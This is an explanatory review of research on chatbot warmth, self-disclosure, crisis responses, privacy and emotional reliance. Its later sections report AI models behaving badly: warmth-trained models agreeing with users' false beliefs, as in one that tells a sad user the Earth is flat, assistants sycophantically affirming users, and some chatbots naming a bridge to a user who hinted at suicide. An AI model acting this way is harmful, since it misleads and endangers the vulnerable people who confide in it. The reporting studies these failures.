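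The largest review of chatbots' social skills in health care leaves open whether a warm manner makes people tell a machine more. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 experiments with a total of 4,525 participants. In each, researchers made a chatbot more socially skilled, for example by adding empathy, humour or small talk. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

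| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users' opinion of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as feeling emotionally validated | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot, or intention to use it | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes, such as pain | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

These four outcomes do not include users' self-disclosure. The review does cover self-disclosure by chatbots, as one of the eleven social skills that researchers gave them. People like socially skilled chatbots better and feel better after using them, which counts in favour of warmth, but these averages don't show that people also tell such chatbots more. The review's search ended in December 2023, so it includes few chatbots comparable to today's assistants.

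### Chatbots that confide first

Some experiments test more than a kind tone by having the chatbot talk about itself. If reciprocity works with machines, people should respond by revealing more about themselves. Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *"I Hear You, I Feel You"*. For three weeks, 47 people used a chatbot that made small talk and asked about sensitive subjects. It disclosed a lot about itself to one group, a little to another and nothing to the third. People gave deeper answers when the chatbot disclosed more, and the effect lasted throughout the study.

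This is the best evidence that a chatbot's manner can deepen what people tell it. Lee's team examined the depth of the answers as well as their length, and three weeks is long enough for much of the novelty to wear off. But each group had only about sixteen people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The chatbot also confided a personal past it doesn't have, so the result concerns relationship-seeking more than warmth. A warm assistant that claimed no life of its own might not have the same effect.

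*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found signs of reciprocity in a larger sample. In the study, 492 students in Germany did a text version of the Fast Friends procedure. The students thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had prepared every reply in advance. Some replies came from real students, and others from PaLM 2, a Google language model that played fictional students.

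The researchers measured self-disclosure as the share of words that referred to the self, to emotions or to other people. Among students who answered deep questions and believed their partner was human, the model's replies averaged 38.0 on this measure and the real students' replies averaged 32.3. Participants averaged 34.8 when reading the model's replies and 33.3 when reading a real student's. People whose partners disclosed more tended to disclose more themselves, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

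Sympathetic responses can't explain the result, because the replies were fixed and no partner could react to what a participant wrote. The result fits reciprocity better. But the difference between the two groups of participants was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the measure is crude, since every word of "I love my family" counts as self-disclosure even though the sentence reveals very little.

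A chatbot's claims to a personal life can also sound odd. In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), people discussing films felt closer to a chatbot when it shared emotions than when it shared facts. One user responded to its account of itself with "I didn't know chatbots had a house!" and then described a day spent at home, working, reading and letting the dog in and out. A few participants in the data-theft experiment called the reciprocal chatbot's stories inauthentic or unnecessary, but none of them objected to its supportive tone.

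### Perceived empathy and privacy

Users often say that empathy makes them open up. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States who had found a chatbot empathetic. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One woman had talked a great deal about her father's death with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations and told her why her feelings made sense.

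Most interviewees did not believe that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them. They valued it for understanding them, which they inferred when it remembered details, asked perceptive follow-up questions or recognised a feeling they hadn't named. They also valued validation and useful advice. By their account, a chatbot can encourage people to confide in it without convincing them that it cares. An assistant could therefore drop every claim to have feelings and still draw out sensitive information.

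Empathy also affected how some people thought about privacy. One man said he would probably share more with a chatbot designed for empathy, because he assumed its makers would prioritize users' security. Another said he let his guard down more easily with an empathetic chatbot because it seemed more human. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy in these conversations. Yet users cannot tell from a chatbot's sympathy who can read the chat or how long the company keeps it.

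Empathy could also backfire. When a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with the user's frustration instead of fixing the problem, a few people felt manipulated, and one said this made her less open.

These interviews are better evidence of how people understand their own behaviour than of what causes it. Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and people may judge a chatbot empathetic because they have confided in it. Still, the interviews and the data-theft experiment both suggest that a sympathetic manner can make disclosure feel less risky.

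### Does it help that nobody is judging?

One man in the interviews, by contrast, said he could tell ChatGPT more because it had no genuine empathy and he wouldn't feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. If many people are like him, a machine's lack of feeling may itself encourage disclosure. But a woman in the same study said she would be less open about her trauma if a chatbot seemed too robotic.

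The strongest support comes from surveys that used no chatbot. In 1998 Charles Turner and colleagues reported on a survey of about 1,700 American males aged 15 to 19. Some answered sensitive questions on paper, while others heard recorded questions through headphones and answered on a laptop. On paper, 1.5% reported having had sex with another male, compared with 5.5% on the laptop. Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau (2008) surveyed university graduates and checked their answers against university records. Graduates reported more sensitive information, and did so more accurately, on a web form than to a telephone interviewer.

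Warmth can't explain these results, because a recorded question and a keypad have hardly any. The surveys also covered things people actually hide, which few chatbot experiments do. But the questions were direct, so the results show that privacy helps people answer honestly when asked, not that they would raise such subjects unprompted.

Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of having no human judge more directly in *It's Only a Computer*. People talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, and the researchers told some that a person was controlling it and others that it was automated. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of disclosing and less concern with making a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. These results measure willingness and emotion, not how much people disclosed.

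*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), a later study by the same group, attributes some disclosure to warmth. Soldiers who had just returned from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to an animated interviewer than on an anonymous checklist. Neither set of answers would have gone on their military record, so the absence of a judge can't explain the difference. Lucas and colleagues think rapport explains it. But the interviewer also held a conversation, which a checklist can't do, so the study has much the same weakness as Cheng's. In a second, larger group, the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

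Annabell Ho and colleagues (2018) studied what happens after people disclose. They had 98 people chat with a partner whom the researchers described as either a chatbot or a person, though a person wrote all the replies. Talking about emotions had the same benefits whichever partner people believed they had. The researchers had told participants what kind of conversation to have, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would choose to confide in a chatbot. But it does suggest that those who confide can benefit without believing a human is listening.

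If the absence of a judge strongly influenced disclosure in general, people should tell machines more than they tell other people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 146 studies that compared human partners with machines performing equally well. It found no significant difference in self-disclosure across the studies that measured it. A Bayesian analysis, which can test for the absence of an effect, found strong evidence that there was none. By the usual convention, "strong" means that the data are at least ten times as probable if there is no difference as if there is one.

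In the same review, people rated machines as less likeable than human partners, on measures that included warmth and friendliness, but disclosed about as much to machines. The two results come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is loose. Still, if liking a partner strongly increased disclosure, people should have disclosed less to machines.

The lack of a difference could also come from two effects that cancel out. People may feel less embarrassed with a machine but also have less reason to make an effort. Two experiments that changed only the partner's label fit this idea.

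*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes the smaller study, by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues. Twenty-two adults each talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote longer answers to Sam and found those conversations more comforting. But their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotion, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. Most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the introduction seems to have affected them even when they didn't believe it.

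The study had only 22 participants and would need repeating before anyone relied on its details. Still, it shows that word count can mislead as a measure of disclosure, because people used more words with Sam but expressed more emotion with D12.

In the larger experiment, the second part of their study, Kleinert and colleagues told some students that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, regardless of which actually wrote the replies. Students who thought they were writing to an AI wrote about 182 words on average, 8% fewer than the 198 written by the others, and felt less close to their partner. The share of self-disclosing words was almost identical, at 34.1 in both groups. The AI label seems to have reduced students' effort without making their writing less personal.

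Neither experiment asked about much that people would be ashamed of. Warren-Smith and her colleagues asked about subjects such as work, health and social life, and the Fast Friends questions include one about a treasured memory. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded anyone with mental health difficulties, which left out many of the people with most reason to fear judgment. The surveys, which asked about stigmatised behaviour, found a clear benefit from privacy. The simplest way to reconcile these results is that having no one there to judge them matters most when people expect to be judged.

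Therapy clients most often said they concealed suicidal thoughts because they feared the consequences, which is also different from fearing judgment. An assistant can seem to remove both fears, but only the company's practices determine whether a disclosure has consequences. The review of verbal cues describes a related belief, called the machine heuristic, that machines handle information more securely than humans do. This belief, which may be wrong, led people to disclose more to a chatbot than to a human.

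### How much comes from warmth, from questions and from the lack of a judge

The following table sorts the main experimental results by what the researchers measured.

| Measure | What increased it | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Talking to an AI counsellor instead of reading information (Cheng); believing that no person controlled the interviewer (Lucas, 2014) | A cheerful manner in high-stakes job interviews |
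| Amount | Requests for personal information (Zhan and colleagues); a human name and introduction (Warren-Smith) | Adding sympathy to those requests (Zhan and colleagues); an AI label (Kleinert and colleagues) |
| Seriousness | A chatbot that confided first (Lee); answering sensitive questions by computer (Turner) | No clear test of a warm tone alone |

How much people disclose clearly depends most on whether they are asked. People told the benign chatbot almost nothing about themselves when it didn't ask for personal information, but nearly everyone revealed something when it did. In the Italian study, too, deeper questions produced the increase in disclosure. No experiment has varied warmth, questions and the presence of a judge together, so any percentage assigned to each would be a guess.

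Warmth on its own probably adds little to the amount people disclose, and the best comparison found a decrease. It more clearly makes people feel comfortable, see less risk and feel closer to the chatbot. They also seem to answer more truthfully. A chatbot that confides first may get deeper answers, but confiding is relationship-seeking, and the main evidence comes from 47 people.

Having no person there to judge them has little overall effect on how much people disclose in ordinary conversation, but it can matter a great deal when the facts are stigmatised. It therefore explains better than warmth why someone might tell a machine about an addiction or thoughts of suicide, and making the assistant colder wouldn't remove this reason to confide.

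The effects of sympathy and questions are harder to separate outside the laboratory, because a warm reply often includes a question. The first section's example of a warm reply to a bereaved woman, "I'm so sorry. What was he like?", both sympathizes and invites her to go on. If warm assistants ask more of these questions, people will disclose more to them even if the sympathy itself adds nothing. On the present evidence, removing the question would probably reduce disclosure more than removing the sympathy.

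People in distress may also behave differently from paid volunteers. Someone who has waited months to tell anybody about an assault may need only a little encouragement, and a cold reply to a first hint might end the conversation. A convincing test would recruit such people, ask them all the same questions, vary only the sympathy of the replies, and have clinicians rate how serious the disclosures are. Until someone runs that test, it remains possible that warmth strongly affects whether people disclose the most serious things.

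## How well do assistants respond to what vulnerable people tell them?

Serious disclosures already reach AI assistants in very large numbers, whatever part warmth plays in prompting them. The best figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fall into more than one group.

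The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these rates to 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new rates. By September the company was claiming more than a billion, according to *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by Common Sense Media, an American child-safety organisation. If the 2025 rates still hold, a billion weekly users would include about 1.5 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

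These numbers could be too high, because software that looks for something rare raises many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them in error, and the estimated rate would be nearly double the true one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough real cases.

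OpenAI's rates could also be too low. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs, so it might leave out the woman with the wine-stained carpet, who only hinted at suicide. OpenAI published no comparable rates for people who disclose grief, abuse or illness.

### Recognising a disclosure and answering it safely

In an early benchmark, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues gave chatbots statements typical of people with suicidal thoughts, delusions and other symptoms. In one, a person who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots named a bridge. Human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Language models responded inappropriately about a fifth of the time, and commercial therapy chatbots did worse. Sentio also judged models' crisis responses inconsistent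 and unsafe in *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, a side-by-side test from the same period.

Companies have since reported much better scores on their own tests. OpenAI compared its October 2025 version of GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The share of replies that met its standard rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rates don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

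OpenAI also wrote the standard for a good reply, and clinicians don't fully agree on what one looks like. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies for the company and agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of them, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one. This improvement is smaller than the improvement in the automated scores, although the two comparisons start from different models.

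A new model can also lose earlier improvements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card*, the next default model scored 0.883 on the mental health test, down from 0.944, which means failures rose from 5.6% to 11.7%. Its score for emotional reliance also fell, from 0.986 to 0.945, while its score on messages showing an intention to self-harm rose slightly. A company that retrains its assistant every few months therefore has to repeat these tests each time.

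Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) shows how much the quality of an assistant's responses depends on the length of the conversation. Anthropic tested several versions of its assistant, Claude, on suicide and self-harm in three ways. The first test used single messages that showed clear risk, and the second used longer conversations. In the third, Claude had to take over real conversations that an older version had sometimes handled badly, which is harder because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already.

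| Model | Single message | Longer conversation | Taking over a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The oldest model scored almost as well as the newest on single messages, but it handled nearly half of the scenarios in the longer tests badly. People who confide in an assistant often do so over many messages, so a score for single messages is a poor measure of how well it would serve them. Anthropic has released newer models since, and it ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on its own website, so actual users may have had better replies.

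Risk can also build up across separate chats. Someone might describe hopelessness on Monday and on Thursday ask an innocent-looking question about medication. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called "safety summaries". A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in a later chat. The company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

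With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on difficult test cases that ran across several chats and by 50% within a single long chat. OpenAI gave only these relative figures, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them probably contained mistakes about the person.

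The most recent outside test was less encouraging. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. With the protections in place, ChatGPT still missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary. It also fell below their 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms.

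Some responses did improve. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance. ChatGPT also refused to tell a teenager how to lose weight without first knowing the teenager's weight. The results differ from the companies' scores partly because a kind and sensible reply fails these tests if it leaves out a referral. Common Sense Media also gets some funding from the industry, including from makers of products it evaluates, though it keeps editorial control.

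Claude did better in an explicit crisis. Common Sense Media (2026) found in March that it offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. But it often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere, and Common Sense Media advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. This fits the companies' own tests. Assistants now usually recognise a plain statement of suicidal intent but are less reliable when the danger emerges slowly or the right kind of help is unclear.

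### Who can read the conversation?

However well an assistant replies, other people may read what the user disclosed. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors sometimes see a whole conversation, but not usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

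Removing a name may not conceal someone's identity, since an account of an abusive marriage that mentions a small town, a job and two children's ages could identify a woman to anyone who knows her. But the reviewers' work includes making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human, so reading one person's confidences can make replies to others safer. Therapists also discuss clients with supervisors, but they normally tell their clients that they do. Someone who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor is analysing their conversations.

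HIPAA, the American health privacy law, does not cover most chatbot companies, because it applies to health care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. Yet many users believe it covers what they tell a chatbot, as Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. Emotional disclosures are also liable to become training data unless the user opts out, and a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later.

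Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to use chatbots this way. The ability to delete a conversation or an account had the largest positive effect, though many participants doubted that deletion would work. Participants found two of the other controls, opting out of training and running the model on their own device, hard to understand.

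In May 2025, a federal judge in New York hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The requirement to preserve new chats ended in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal privilege that protects conversations with a therapist, and that a court could require the company to hand over users' chats.

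In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that staff reviewed conversations about harming others and could report an imminent threat to the police. At that time, the company did not report people at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. This policy would reassure the therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts because they feared being committed to hospital.

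None of this addresses the most immediate threat to the woman with the carpet, which is that her partner searches her phone. A chat that isn't saved to her account history would help her, and an extra login step might too. But Kwesi and colleagues found that this step made people less willing to use a chatbot, even though they recognised that it protected them, because it got in the way at a vulnerable moment.

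### What happens after the reply?

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in The New York Times in 2025 that the chatbot had advised her daughter to seek professional help. It could not tell anyone or check on her the next day, and she took her own life.

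A therapist who knew what Rottenberg had told ChatGPT could have made a safety plan with her and seen her again within days. But Rottenberg had a therapist and kept those thoughts from them. If ChatGPT had been able to alert someone, she might not have told it either. Anyone designing a system to follow up on such disclosures has to consider how many people it would deter from saying anything, and nobody knows that number.

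Current assistants follow up very little. Safety summaries help ChatGPT respond more carefully, but only if the person comes back. OpenAI can notify a teenager's linked parent, and it has announced a similar trusted-contact feature for adults. Common Sense Media received no alerts when its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. It received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations.

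OpenAI disputes this result. It told NPR that a link between two accounts takes several hours to start working and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alert. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts during a crisis would get no alerts for the first several hours.

Human staff could follow up on the most serious cases, but they have far too many conversations to review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. Anthropic has internal procedures for cases that reach it from outside, such as through another user's report, so somebody else has to notice the risk first. Staff then assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is.

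Software can more easily refer people to help. On Claude's website, a small model scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and displays a banner when it finds them. The banner lets the user call a helpline, chat with a trained person or find services in their country. Anthropic gets the listings from ThroughLine, whose network covers more than 170 countries. ChatGPT also directs people to crisis lines.

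These are useful introductions, but they fall short of a warm referral. An assistant could supply part of what is missing by staying in the conversation at three in the morning while someone works out what to say on the phone, or by helping them write a note for a doctor. But it can't tell whether anyone answered the call. The banner is also designed for suicide and self-harm, so the woman with the carpet might see a crisis line and still need Claude to suggest a domestic violence service.

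### Does warmth make the answer worse?

People in distress often say things that are untrue, for example that nobody would miss them or that their tablets are poisoning them. A good reply should be kind to the person without agreeing with the belief. There is experimental evidence that training a model to be warm makes this harder.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to be warmer. They started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply with more empathy, informality and validation while keeping the meaning and facts the same, then trained the models on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the results sounded warmer.

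Next, they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with answers that could be checked. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the subject. Warmth training increased the error rate by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and subjects.

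The researchers also had the user express a feeling, an attitude to the model or a mistaken belief in a sentence added to each question, and the gap between the warm and original models changed.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Deference or admiration towards the model | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11 |
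| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

When users expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In an example from the paper, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model politely explains that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

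The paper's abstract gives a larger figure of 10 to 30 points, which University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats. That range can't describe the average effect, because the average increases for the four subjects are all below 10 points, and even for sad users with mistaken beliefs the average is far below 30. Gaps that large must come from particular combinations of model, subject and added sentence, and the averages also include combinations with smaller gaps. For an assistant chosen at random, 7 to 12 points is the better estimate.

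Retraining can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was responsible for the higher error rates. They retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so they did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth on error rates from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

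Instructing the models to be warm, without retraining them, had a smaller and less consistent effect, but one model's accuracy still dropped by up to 14 points when the user held a mistaken belief. This matters for the many products built by adding a page of personality instructions to someone else's model.

The rewriting may be a weak point. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making replies warmer, the models would have learned to soften corrections, and the experiment would partly have tested that instead of warmth. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten replies to guard against this. A defender of warmth could fairly say that the study shows what happens when developers train for warmth and nothing else. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect.

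The models also date from 2024, and the questions, which covered facts such as the capital of France, had little to do with crises. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so warmth training probably wouldn't lead a model to explain a method of suicide. A warm model is more likely to do harm by agreeing with a user, such as a man who is sure that his family would be better off without him. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

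Anthropic had its models take over older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

Yet Opus did better than Sonnet at taking over conversations about suicide and self-harm, scoring 91% against 73%. A model that rarely contradicts people in general can still respond well in a crisis if its developers train it to. The two tests used different conversations, so they are only loosely comparable, but the results are evidence against the idea that a warmer assistant must handle serious disclosures worse.

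A reply can be both warm and firm. OpenAI gives an example in which a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT thanks him for telling it how he feels, says plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, and suggests ways to calm down and people to talk to. One chosen example doesn't show how often ChatGPT replies this way. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on replies in which skilled therapists disagree kindly, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they say it is an open question whether either method would preserve both.

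### What clinical trials show

The evidence so far has been about replies, but clinical trials measure whether people get better, and some of the results are good. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot they had built specifically for treatment. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among participants with depression, scores on a standard 0-to-27 questionnaire fell over the four weeks by an average of 6.1 points for those who used Therabot and 2.6 points for those who waited. Users also rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

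The benefit looks less certain when trials are combined. In 2023 Han Li and colleagues pooled randomised trials of chatbots and found reductions of 0.64 standard deviations in depression (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.12) and 0.70 in distress (0.18 to 1.22). *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 trials with 2,220 participants and found a smaller reduction in depression of 0.46. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.02 to an increase of 0.10, so the trials are compatible with a large benefit or none.

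The trials differed a great deal. Huang and colleagues calculated that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a reduction of 1.50 standard deviations to an increase of 0.58. Some chatbots appear to help some people with depression, but the average seems too uncertain to predict what any particular one will do.

The same review offers some support for warmth. People were more likely to keep using chatbots that responded to their emotions, gave structured feedback and interacted with them often. Many people abandon mental health apps early, which limits how much the apps can help them. But emotional responsiveness was less consistently linked to improvement than to continued use, so it may keep people in a programme without making the programme work better.

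These results may not apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. A treatment chatbot has a defined purpose, and its developers can build it around exercises that therapists already know to be useful. Trials screen their participants and often exclude people at high risk of suicide, while anyone can use a general assistant. Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list also shows only whether it works better than waiting, not whether it works as well as a therapist.

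Supervision is probably the biggest difference. In the Therabot trial, staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times out of concern for a participant's safety, and another 13 times to correct something inappropriate the chatbot had said. Those 28 interventions amount to about one for every four of the 106 people given the chatbot. The trial was therefore partly a test of a chatbot supervised by staff who could phone a participant the next day.

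## Does warmth make vulnerable people rely on assistants?

Someone who gets help from an assistant on a bad night has good reason to return to it, so some reliance is a sign that the assistant works. For vulnerable people, that reliance could become emotional dependence in two ways. Warmth might affect them more strongly than it affects others, or it might affect everyone about equally while vulnerable people talk to assistants more.

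Vulnerable people could become more attached to a warm assistant because they talk to it more often, or because warmth affects them more strongly. Suppose a widower talks to an assistant every evening and a colleague uses it once a month. If each warm conversation makes both men equally more eager for another, the widower will still end up far more attached. If grief makes him respond more strongly to warmth, the assistant might need to treat him differently from his colleague. Few researchers have done the studies needed to distinguish these explanations, which would vary warmth and compare its effect on vulnerable people with its effect on others. There is already good evidence that vulnerable people use assistants more for support. For example, the Israeli survey found that distress was the main predictor of use.

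### A month with a colder or friendlier model

The largest experiment on this subject comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults, similar to the national population in age, gender and race, to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

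The researchers adjusted the model's manner by changing its internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it passes through a series of layers. The team used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a bond and the other avoiding it, to calculate a single list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector at one layer makes the model seek a relationship, and subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. Multiplying the vector by one half first halves the adjustment.

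The five settings ranged from −1 (coldest) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). At 0, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B behaved as it normally would. In a separate check with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with the setting, and the replies stayed coherent. Steering also held up better than written instructions when simulated users asked the model to change its manner.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of these settings. They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional topics, such as health or relationships, and the other half to debate UK policy. Finally, they randomized whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results.

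The main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking settings and the two cold ones. People scored 6.0 points higher out of 100 on separation distress after relationship-seeking conversations than after cold ones. The researchers measured this distress by how much people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares other effects of the model's manner with those of the topic.

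| Measure (0 to 100) | Relationship-seeking instead of cold | Emotional topics instead of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Relationship-seeking had the largest effect on whether people felt understood, but the conversation topic affected reliance about three times as much as relationship-seeking did. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers measured reliance. They asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the model between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. A conversation about a difficult boss gives someone more advice to act on than a debate about UK policy does. But the gap in reliance between emotional and political topics also grew from 7.2 points in the first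 week to 10.1 in the fourth, which the wording of the questions alone doesn't easily explain.

If the topic matters this much, vulnerable people could come to rely more on an assistant just because they have more troubles to discuss. The trial can't show whether they also respond more strongly to the assistant's manner, because these results are averages for the general population.

The study also doesn't isolate warmth. The friendlier settings combined a kind tone with simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and the study compared them with models made deliberately cold. A kind assistant that claimed no feelings might have produced less attachment, or just as much. Steering also made the model more sycophantic, so some people may have grown attached because it agreed with them.

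Attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that strong emotional displays and claims to have a human life put people off. On their scale, the typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.28, below the peak but much closer to it than to the cold end. Toning down an extremely intimate assistant could therefore make people more attached to it, at least at first.

At the start of the month, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold models more. Separation distress rose in both groups, though somewhat faster among people using the relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

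At the end, participants could stop immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest at moderate relationship-seeking, but the coldest model also got many goodbyes, so the friendlier and colder settings did not differ significantly overall. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

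Four weeks of conversations with relationship-seeking models had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm over this period, but not serious harm to a few people or effects from talking for hours a day. People felt a little better immediately after talking to the friendlier models, but that advantage faded.

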